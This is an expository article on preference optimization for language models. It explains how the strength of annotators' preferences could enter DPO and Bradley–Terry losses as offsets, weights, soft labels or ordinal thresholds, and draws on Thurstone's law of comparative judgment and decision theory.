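# How the strength of a preference should enter preference optimization objectives

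## Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the mark form a preference pair, and a training set holds thousands of these pairs. Developers use the technique late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to move it towards answers that people find more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. Some annotation projects also ask annotators how much better the preferred response is, but the standard training objectives do not use this information.

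Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, criticize direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, for taking only the order of two responses into account. They start from the contrast between a marginal preference and a preference against harmful content. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example of a marginal preference from its annotator guidelines. Two responses correctly describe photosynthesis and how light intensity affects it, and the one with a better layout and a few more facts is presented as only slightly better. The difference would be much larger if a prompt asked how to get a bathroom really clean, and one response warned against mixing bleach with ammonia while the other recommended the mixture, which gives off a toxic gas. In the training data, both pairs have the same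 form: a prompt, a winner and a loser.

### The reward model and its loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of using such data, begins with a reward model. This is a network, often a copy of the language model with an extra output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Annotators never supply that number. They supply comparisons, so the developers need an assumption that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The model then gives the probability of the annotator's choice as

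σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

When the reward gap Δ between two responses is 0, the model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to choose either one. The predicted probability that the annotator chooses the response with the higher reward rises to 88% at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves Δ unchanged, so it doesn't affect these probabilities.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair this means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability above, which is the Bradley–Terry loss:

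−log σ(Δ).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards and falls towards zero as the preferred response's reward rises above the other's. It depends only on the two rewards and which response was preferred. A second training stage then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high rewards.

### From the reward to the implicit reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The method follows from a short derivation.

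The reinforcement learning stage maximizes the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. For any reward function r, the best possible model under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

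Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the trained model's probability, π_ref the reference model's probability, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. In words, the best model takes the reference model and shifts probability towards responses with high reward. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

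r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the gap. What remains of the reward is β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and this is the implicit reward. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the gap becomes

Δ = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

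DPO puts this Δ into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly, so the language model also serves as the reward model. Because the loss has the same form, most ways of adding preference strength to a reward model's loss apply to DPO unchanged.

The coefficient β was introduced as the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to give the reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 20, which means the odds of the preferred response against the other must rise by a factor of about 485 million relative to the reference model. With β at 0.5, the same gap requires a difference of 4, a factor of about 55. The first factor is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,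 often several hundred of them, so small changes at each token compound. A larger β therefore lets the model reach a given gap while staying closer to the reference.

Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β means small updates as well as a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. Its final divergence from the reference rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the weaker penalty would suggest, but it shrank at values below 0.002 because the updates were too weak to move the model far. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, rescale the updates and so hide part of this effect. In Kruzhilov's account, β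 equals the penalty coefficient divided by the noise scale of the annotators' judgments, and the usual formulation sets that scale to one.

### How a pair loses influence

The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the gap Δ is −σ(−Δ). This is always negative, so training always pushes the gap upwards. The strength of the push is σ(−Δ), which is also the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice.

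| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the annotator's choice, σ(Δ) | Loss, −log σ(Δ) | Force on the gap, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At a reward gap of 4, a pair has about one twenty-eighth of the training weight it had at 0. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round has more weight than one at 0, approaching 1 as the error grows. In DPO, this weight, times β, scales the update that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weighting important because the language model could degenerate when they removed it and gave every pair constant weight.

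The loss therefore gives pairs different weights, but the weights depend on the model's current state, not on how much better the annotator judged the preferred response to be. At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every gap is 0 and the photosynthesis pair and the bathroom pair both have a weight of one half. After that, their weights differ only if the model learns one pair faster than the other. If the model quickly learns to reject the toxic mixture, the bathroom pair's weight shrinks early, and later updates come mostly from pairs that are harder to fit, including pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality.

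### Why one label sets no target for the gap

Since σ(−Δ) is positive at every finite gap, a larger gap always means a lower loss, and no value of Δ is the best one. This is a consequence of having a single label. Suppose instead that many annotators judged the same pair and that a share η of them chose the first response. The average loss would then have the derivative σ(Δ) − η, which is zero where the predicted probability equals the share. Solving for the gap gives

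Δ = log [η / (1 − η)].

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this result for predictors of any form, taking the value to be infinite when η is 1. The target is 0.41 for a share of 60%, 1.39 for 80% and 4.6 for 99%. So with enough annotators per pair, the ordinary loss would distinguish the photosynthesis pair from the bathroom pair without any strength labels, if people disagree more about one than the other.

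Preference data rarely contain that many judgments, and a single label always gives a share of 100%, whatever the wider population of annotators thinks. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a true preference of 80% that looks unanimous in a small sample. With three annotators, this happens about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When the labels are unanimous, the fitted gap is infinite and the best model gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the penalty coefficient.

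In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response separately. They prove that the implicit reward gap of every training pair then tends to infinity for any β above zero. In their analysis, β can slow this growth but cannot stop it. The loss also constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so its minimizers include models that give the losing response zero probability and the winning response almost none.

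A real network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so it does not adjust each response separately, and similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's gaps. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumption is closer to practice than it seems, because models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one or a few labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the 6,766 pairs in the HelpSteer2-Preference training set. Their Bradley–Terry reward models overfitted when trained on the data for more than one pass. In practice, developers stop training long before any gap becomes enormous. The size of a gap therefore depends on when they stopped and how easily the model learned the pair, so a large gap is not evidence that the annotator saw a large difference.

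### What annotators can report

HelpSteer2-Preference gave its annotators seven options. Six combine a direction with one of three strengths, and the seventh rejects both responses. The table gives the wording of the options that favour Response 1; those that favour Response 2 swap the response numbers and have positive scores.

| Option | What the guidelines reserve it for | Score |
|---|---|---|
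| Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2 | Minor differences in clarity or formatting, or a matter of taste; both responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well | −1 |
| Response 1 is better than Response 2 | One response is clearly better, but the worse one is often still acceptable | −2 |
| Response 1 is much better than Response 2 | One response is correct and the other is wrong, or only one follows the instructions, or readability differs greatly | −3 |
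| Neither response is valid | Both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless | −100 |

The scale has no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues left it out to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice, and under the guidelines the shorter response wins when everything else is equal. The strength label indicates whether the preferred response is slightly better, better or much better, which the dataset stores as 1, 2 or 3 once the direction is known. These numbers give only an order, because the guidelines do not specify that the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal, or relate either step to units of reward.

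### Where strength can enter the loss

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, sort earlier methods for reward models into offsets, weights and soft labels, and derive an ordinal likelihood as an alternative. Together with two further options, that makes six places for strength to enter:

- An offset m goes inside the logistic function, −log σ(Δ − m), so that a stronger label demands a larger gap.
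- A weight w multiplies the loss of the pair, −w log σ(Δ).
- A soft label p replaces the full certainty of the single label with a target probability, −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).
- An ordinal likelihood replaces the two-way choice with the probability of the exact category that the annotator picked, which depends on where the thresholds between categories lie.
- A variable scale stretches or shrinks the gap for some prompts or pairs, whereas a single fixed β, as *MixDPO* (2026) points out, treats all annotations as equally decisive.
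- A score computed by a model can take the place of the annotator's strength label in any of these positions.

Papers on these methods use the word "margin" for several different quantities. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the "DPO margin" is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. Kruzhilov uses the word for that difference before it is multiplied by β. For Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, the margin is the number that the loss subtracts from the reward difference. Wang and colleagues apply "margin term" to the annotator's score itself, and one of their losses subtracts that score directly, so a 3 on the questionnaire is treated as three units of reward. Using separate names makes this conversion from score to reward explicit. The reward gap is the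 difference in reward that the model currently assigns, the strength label is the score that the annotator reported, and the offset is a number chosen by the objective's designer, perhaps with the strength label as a guide.

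## What a strength label can mean

An annotator who marks a response as "much better" may be reporting a large difference in quality. The same words also suit an annotator who is very sure which response is better, or one who thinks that a lot depends on the answer. Often all of this is true at once, as with the warning against mixing bleach and ammonia. In other pairs the meanings come apart:

| Pair | Difference in quality | Certainty about which is better | Stakes |
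|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same answer, one with a typing error | Small | High | Low |
| Two solutions to a hard chess puzzle, one with a mistake that few readers would spot | Large | Low | Low |
| Two correct answers on what to do about a gas leak, one opening with the advice to leave the building and the other ending with it | Small | High | High |

An annotator could reasonably call the difference in the gas leak pair large because a life could depend on it. That annotator is judging quality by what is at stake, and will use the scale differently from one who only compares the texts.

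The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines do not make clear what a strength label measures. Under them, a correct response is "much better" than a wrong one whether the mistake concerns a capital city or a drug dose, so the label does not reflect how much is at stake. It also does not reflect certainty, because "slightly better" covers both matters of taste, on which people disagree, and small improvements in clarity, on which they may all agree.

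A strength label is best used in the loss as an offset if it reports a difference in quality, as a soft label if it reports certainty, and as a weight if it reports how much is at stake.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists faced this problem a century ago, when they built scales for the quality of handwriting and children's drawings. They counted how often judges preferred one specimen to another and assumed that differences noticed equally often are equal. Under this assumption, if 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, then C is as far above B as B is above A. Thurstone argued in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) that the assumption holds only when the specimens are equally ambiguous.

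The argument uses a general law, which Thurstone set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* the same year. A specimen does not look equally good on every occasion or to every judge. Impressions of it vary around a typical value, its scale value S, and Thurstone called the standard deviation of these impressions the discriminal dispersion, written d here. The judge picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. The distance between two specimens is then

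S₁ − S₂ = x · √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and x is the observed proportion of choices converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.55 for 71% and 2.33 for 99%). The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, so a proportion of choices gives the distance between two specimens only as a multiple of that standard deviation. In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, all dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero. The square root is then the same for every pair, so equal proportions mean equal distances.

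In Thurstone's counterexample, the dispersions grow by half from one specimen to the next. Suppose A has a dispersion of 1, B 1.5 and C 2.25, and B lies one unit above A and C one and a half units above B. Judges will prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the distance from B to C is 50% larger. Equal distances can also produce unequal proportions. If B and C have the same scale value, somewhere above A, but C is much harder to judge, then in Thurstone's rough figures B beats A 90 or 95% of the time and C beats A only 70 or 80%.

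Thurstone was willing to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, which look alike and differ only in how heavy they are. The assumption seemed unlikely to hold for English compositions, and a language model's responses are much more like compositions than weights. The dispersions can be estimated if judges compare every specimen with every other. Each pair supplies an equation, and five or more specimens supply enough to solve for all the scale values, the dispersions and a single shared correlation. Most prompts in a preference dataset come with only two responses, which is too few for this method.

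### Gap and noise in the Bradley–Terry model

Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that in both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the probability of a choice depends on the difference in worth between two objects, and that the models differ only in that Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve and Thurstone a normal one. The usual loss also makes Thurstone's Case V assumption, because it fixes the noise scale at 1 for every pair.

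Khorasani and colleagues relax it by giving each prompt its own noise scale q. The annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus q times a random error, and the annotator picks the response with the better impression. With independent errors from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose differences follow a logistic curve, the probability of preferring the response with the higher reward is

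σ(Δ / q).

| Reward gap Δ | Noise scale q | Δ / q | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

A reward gap of 2 thus produces 88% agreement on a clear prompt and 62% on one where judgments vary four times as widely. Multiplying all rewards for a prompt and its noise scale by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so binary choices identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale, Δ/q. More annotators make the estimate of this ratio more precise but cannot separate the gap from the noise.

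In these terms, Δ is the difference in quality, and certainty about the direction depends on Δ/q. The formula accounts for stakes only if the reward already includes them.

### Strength from choices, or as a judgment of its own

For much of the twentieth century, most economists held that preferences only rank options and that choices reveal nothing beyond the ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call this position ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. Someone who chooses coffee over tea shows which drink they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

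Repeated choices offer a way round this objection if people are not perfectly consistent. Write p(a, b) for the probability that someone picks a over b. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave conditions under which there is a utility function u such that

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The result does not require a logistic or normal curve, and it fixes u up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius. The main condition is that if p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d), then p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d). Two options that tie with each other must therefore do equally well against any third option. Thurstone's specimens B and C break this rule, since they tie but B beats A far more often than C does. Pairwise comparisons among several options can therefore reveal unequal noise.

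Differences in noise between prompts are harder to detect. Annotators do not compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, so even perfect data would give each prompt a utility scale with its own unit. Cattelan describes a related limit in consumer research. If two beverage studies have no drink in common, paired comparisons cannot show how the drinks in one relate to those in the other.

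In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, the decision analysts Dyer and Sarin (1979) start from preference differences instead of deriving them from choice frequencies. In a companion paper on group decisions, they obtain these differences by asking people to order them. Each person therefore ranks the options and, separately, the differences between them, and a measurable value function has to reproduce both rankings.

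Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, use the textbook example of a doctor who scores five cities as places to work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. By these scores, moving from Chicago to Los Angeles is a bigger improvement (25 points) than moving from Los Angeles to Boston (20 points). Squaring each score and dividing by 100 keeps the cities in the same order but changes the improvements to 13.75 and 20 points, so the move to Boston is now the bigger one. The doctor's ranking of the cities fits both sets of scores, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the size of the improvements.

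Critics object that such judgments don't correspond to any choice a person could make. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who would answer a question about the strength of two preferences "by asking what it meant". Farquhar and Keller (1989), in *Preference intensity measurement*, blame much of the controversy on poor measurement procedures and want a procedure whose results can be confirmed by actual choices. Dyer replies that, in practice, people are quite willing to compare improvements when asked.

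A strength label is a crude version of the judgment that Dyer and Sarin ask for, because the annotator grades one pair at a time and never compares one improvement with another. Two pairs labeled "better" may contain improvements of very different sizes, and it is an open question whether annotators apply the categories consistently across prompts.

### Two ways to combine an offset with a noise scale

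Suppose that a designer turns each strength label into an offset m and also has an estimate of the prompt's noise scale q. Khorasani and colleagues consider two quantities that could go inside the logistic function:

- (Δ − m) / q, which they call whole-residual;
- Δ/q − m, which they call advantage-only.

Both expressions come from σ((Δ − c)/q), the probability that the annotator's momentary impression of the difference exceeds a threshold c. If the threshold is m units of reward, then c = m and the argument of σ is (Δ − m)/q. If it is m units of that prompt's noise, then c = mq and the argument is Δ/q − m. The designer therefore has to decide whether a label of 2 means two units of reward or two units of noise. The table shows the gap at which each expression equals zero when m = 2.

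| | (Δ − m) / q | Δ/q − m |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the label | Reward | Noise |
| Gap needed when q = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap needed when q = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Expected agreement at that gap when q = 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Expected agreement at that gap when q = 4 | 62% | 88% |

With (Δ − m)/q, a given label always corresponds to the same reward gap Δ, which fits an annotator who reports differences in quality. The noise scale q only affects how sharply the loss changes when the gap falls short. With Δ/q − m, a given label always corresponds to the same level of agreement, which fits an annotator who reports certainty, and noisy prompts require a larger gap to satisfy the same label. Neither expression gives the probability of the label itself, because an impression strong enough for "better" may also be strong enough for "much better".

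The data do little to show which meaning is right. Khorasani and colleagues found that stronger labels predict more agreement among annotators, but they point out that this could reflect either a larger gap or a gap that is larger relative to the noise.

### When offsets identify the noise scale

With (Δ − m)/q, the offset is a known number of reward units, and a known length can in principle calibrate an unknown scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove when this works. Their theorem concerns a single prompt and takes the values of (Δ − m)/q as known for all its comparisons. These values determine q and the reward gaps unless there is a way to assign one number h to each response so that every offset equals the difference between two of these numbers:

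m = h(preferred response) − h(other response).

If such numbers exist, the rewards can absorb them, so a different noise scale with suitably adjusted rewards produces exactly the same values.

Three responses a, b and c are enough to see how the theorem works. Suppose that annotators prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. Reward gaps add up, so the gap between a and c equals the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Write t for the value of (Δ − m)/q in each comparison. Adding the values for the two short steps and subtracting the value for the long one cancels the rewards:

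t(a, b) + t(b, c) − t(a, c) = −[m(a, b) + m(b, c) − m(a, c)] / q.

If all three labels are "slightly better" and each gives an offset of 1, the bracket equals 1. If the values of t are 1, 0 and 1.5, then −0.5 = −1/q, so q must be 2 and the gaps are 3, 1 and 4. But if the label for a against c is "better", with an offset of 2, the bracket is 0 and q drops out of the equation, so the values of t can't determine it. For example, gaps of 3, 1 and 4 with q = 2 give t values of 1, 0 and 1, and gaps of 5, 1 and 6 with q = 4 give the same values.

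The theorem implies that the noise scale can be identified only when the offsets do not add up. If an annotator's labels measured quality perfectly, like distances along a ruler, the offsets would add up and the noise scale would remain unknown. On a three-category scale, the offsets will often fail to add up just because the scale is coarse. If A is "much better" than B and B is "much better" than C, the offset between A and C would need to be 6, but the highest available is 3. The estimate of q would then depend on the numbers the designer assigned to the categories.

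Prompts in real datasets rarely meet the condition. In the HelpSteer2 training data used by Khorasani and colleagues, none of the 6,765 prompts does, leaving aside records that compare a response with itself. All but one have a single distinct pair of responses, and the other has two pairs with no response in common. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts meet the condition. Eleven of them have the same two responses more than once with different labels, and one has a genuine cycle of comparisons. Even for these 12 prompts, the theorem does not apply directly, because annotators supply labels and not the values of t.

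Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, which pools information across the dataset instead of estimating q separately for each prompt. They restrict the network's output to between 0.5 and 2. The fitted scale reflects how far the implicit reward gaps of auxiliary models fall above or below the offsets. It may capture ordinary model error as well as ambiguity in the prompt. The researchers also prove that, between two otherwise identical prompts, the fitted scale can be larger for the one whose responses vary more in length. Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length removes this effect in the case they analyze.

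### Why strength should matter at all

If a model could give the best available response to every prompt, the training data would only need to identify which response was best. In practice, the same parameters serve all prompts, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference model. Improving the response to one prompt may therefore worsen the response to another or limit how much it can improve.

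*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that binary comparisons cannot settle these trade-offs. In its example, Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while Model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far more valuable.

Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. The developers' annotated datasets would be identical. Any training method that uses only these datasets must therefore select the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

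The argument also leads to an answer to Machina's question. The medical correction is a bigger improvement than a spelling correction if the developer would choose a model with only the medical correction over a model with only the spelling correction. This is a real choice, though annotators rarely face it. This definition of strength also includes stakes, because a developer choosing between models cares about the consequences of each answer.

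Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. The constant cancels in every reward gap, but the multiplier must be the same for all prompts. Binary choices don't determine each prompt's multiplier, because the rewards and noise scale of any one prompt can be scaled by the same factor without affecting the choices. Because gap and noise are confounded in this way, we cannot tell from binary choices how large a reward gap on one prompt is relative to a gap on another.

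The exchange rate would matter even for a model with unlimited capacity. In the formula behind DPO, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Doubling a prompt's reward gap therefore squares this factor. The gaps determine how much of the permitted movement away from the reference model goes to each prompt.

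Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run to show that trade-offs occur in practice. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end of the run than at the start. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because the loss on a held-out example can also rise when the model generalizes badly or the example is mislabeled.

A more direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, stated how much it was worth to them, and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, an objective that used the stated amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two objectives disagreed, the one that used the amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (a tie between the models counted as correct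 for either choice). So strength helped to resolve conflicts between prompts, but it changed which model was selected in only about one case in eight.

### Do choice frequencies already reveal the gaps?

A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could reply that the proof assumes each comparison yields only a winner, while the model works with probabilities. If every prompt had the same noise scale, the share of annotators who choose the better response would determine each pair's gap. The gaps would share a unit, so a developer could add them across prompts.

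The reply holds if its premise is true, but Whitfill and Slocum dispute the premise with an example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to an otherwise identical answer with one. Nearly everyone also prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If the level of agreement is the same for both pairs, they get the same reward gap.

Thurstone's law explains how this can happen. Two almost identical responses produce almost identical impressions, so the correlation ρ between the impressions is close to 1 and very little noise remains in their difference. If all dispersions are 1, a gap of only 0.3 leads to 98% agreement when ρ is 0.99, while independent impressions require a gap of 3 for the same agreement. Because the noise depends on how similar the two responses are, a separate noise scale for every prompt would not fully correct for it.

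Agreement frequencies are also uninformative near 100%. Under a common noise scale, 99% agreement corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and 99.99% to a gap of 9.2, but telling these apart requires finding the one annotator in ten thousand who disagrees. The most serious errors are likely to be in this range.

Two further objections by Whitfill and Slocum are less convincing. They write that a single comparison per pair cannot show how often people would choose each response. That is true of a pair in isolation, but a reward model fits one function to many pairs. If annotators usually reject one kind of flaw and split evenly over another, the model can learn both rates from single labels. They also report that their annotators' stated strengths do not follow a logistic distribution, as they think the Bradley–Terry model implies they should. But the model assumes logistic noise in judgments of the same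 pair and does not restrict how the gap between responses varies across a dataset.

Their remedy is to measure strength in money. For more than 25,000 pairs, annotators stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The value was 6.34 for a question about data structures where the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair of accurate answers about the nuclear family. Money has a natural unit, so an improvement worth 5 should count as much as five improvements worth 1.

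Measuring the strength of a preference in money depends on its own assumptions. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a doctor who is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor. Pricing the difference between the cities at $20,000 assumes that the amount would be the same at any salary, but a richer doctor might pay more to live in Los Angeles. Whitfill and Slocum make the corresponding assumption about their annotators, and the amounts those annotators named were only hypothetical. The amount an annotator would pay for correct medical advice may also differ from its value to the patient who will follow it.

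Ordinary strength labels solve only part of the original problem, because they only rank preferences by strength. The proof by Whitfill and Slocum extends to these labels. Two developers could agree on the label of every pair and still disagree about whether one "much better" outweighs two cases of "better".

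## Strength as an ordered category

Psychometrics, the field that builds measurement scales from people's judgments, models how a person picks a category when the labels give only an order.

Suppose that an annotator compares two responses with a reward gap of Δ. As in Thurstone's law, the annotator's impression of the difference is Δ plus a random error. Thresholds divide the scale of possible impressions into bands, one for each category, and the annotator picks the category whose band contains the impression. If the error follows the standard logistic distribution, the impression falls below a threshold b with probability σ(b − Δ). A category with lower threshold a and upper threshold b therefore has the probability

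P = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ).

This is the ordinal likelihood, and training maximizes it for the category that the annotator chose.

A scale with three strengths in each direction and no tie has five thresholds, say −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. "Slightly better" covers impressions between 0 and 1, "better" those between 1 and 2, and "much better" those above 2. With a gap of 1.5, the annotator prefers the other response with probability σ(−1.5) = 0.18. The probability of "slightly better" is σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) = 0.20, the probability of "better" is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.24, and the remaining 0.38 is the probability of "much better".

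| Reward gap Δ | Other response better, in any degree | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The model gives the same probability of preferring the other response as the Bradley–Terry model, because the threshold at 0 separates the two directions, and it also predicts the strength label. A gap of 1.5 lies in the band for "better", but the most likely label at that gap is "much better" because the top band has no upper limit.

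### From scores to thresholds

In 1952 the statistician Henry Scheffé published a method for judges who grade each comparison on a seven-point scale. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, explains that the method gives each category a numerical score, such as −3 to 3, and assumes that the average score for a pair equals the difference in merit between the two items. Ordinary least squares then estimates the merits. The method uses strength, but the statistician has to choose the scores, and the average score on a bounded scale cannot keep increasing as fast as the difference in merit. In the example above, the average score is 1.5 when the difference is 1.5, but only 2.8 when the difference is 4.

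Rao and Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 to handle judges who cannot tell two items apart, a narrower problem than grading the strength of a preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a judge may not notice a small difference, and so declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −α and α. The probability of a win becomes σ(Δ − α). The statistician estimates α from the data instead of choosing a score for ties. Glenn and David had built the same model in 1960 with a normal curve.

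Davidson objected in 1970 that this breaks a rule of the original model, Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of a win against a loss depend only on the merits of the two items and equal e^Δ. Davidson restored the rule by making the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(win) : P(tie) : P(loss) = e^(Δ/2) : 2ν : e^(−Δ/2).

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Suppose α and ν are set so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 1.5, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 60% wins, 33% ties and 7% losses, while Davidson's predicts 46%, 44% and 10%. The odds of a win against a loss are 8.7 in Rao and Kupper's model and 4.5 (e^1.5) in Davidson's.

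Samejima's graded response model of 1969 extended thresholds to any number of ordered categories, for graded answers to test questions. The probability of reaching a given grade or higher rises with the student's ability along an S-shaped curve, and the probability of an exact grade is the difference between two neighboring curves. Each question has its own thresholds and slope, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

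Agresti presented two models for paired comparisons with ordered categories. The cumulative model is the threshold model described above, with any number of categories. It reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with two categories and to Rao and Kupper's with three. In the adjacent-categories model, Δ instead changes the odds between neighboring categories. A category with score v has probability proportional to exp(c_v + vΔ), where c_v reflects how common the category is. Cattelan notes that with three categories this is Davidson's model.

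Agresti tested both models on a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-category scale. The cumulative model put the thresholds at ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The band for a moderate preference, from 0.83 to 2.40, is more than three times as wide as the band for a mild one. The model estimates a gap of 1.94 between the best and worst ribbons. It predicts 11.6 strong and 11.0 moderate preferences for the better of the two, and the secretaries gave 12 and 13.

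*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on questionnaires in human–computer interaction, warns that the psychological distances between ordered answers may be uneven, and the ribbon thresholds do look unevenly spaced. But the adjacent-categories model with evenly spaced scores fitted the same 300 comparisons just as well, and estimating the scores from the data did not significantly improve the fit. A modest dataset may therefore not be enough to determine how the categories are spaced.

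Graded outcomes can come from match scores as well as questionnaires. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) applies a four-category cumulative model to tennis, treating a 2–0 win as a stronger outcome than a 2–1 win.

### What a label does to the reward gap

The derivative of the log-likelihood shows how each label acts during training. Write u = σ(a − Δ) and v = σ(b − Δ), so that the probability of the category is v − u. The derivative of σ(b − Δ) with respect to Δ is −v(1 − v), and likewise for u. The probability therefore changes at the rate

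u(1 − u) − v(1 − v) = (v − u)(u + v − 1).

Dividing by the probability v − u gives the derivative of its logarithm:

σ(a − Δ) + σ(b − Δ) − 1.

This is the force on the gap. It is positive when Δ is below the band's midpoint, (a + b)/2, zero at the midpoint, and negative above it. The table gives its value for the example's thresholds.

| Label | Band | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1.5 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
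| Slightly better | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.93 |
| Better | 1 to 2 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.83 |
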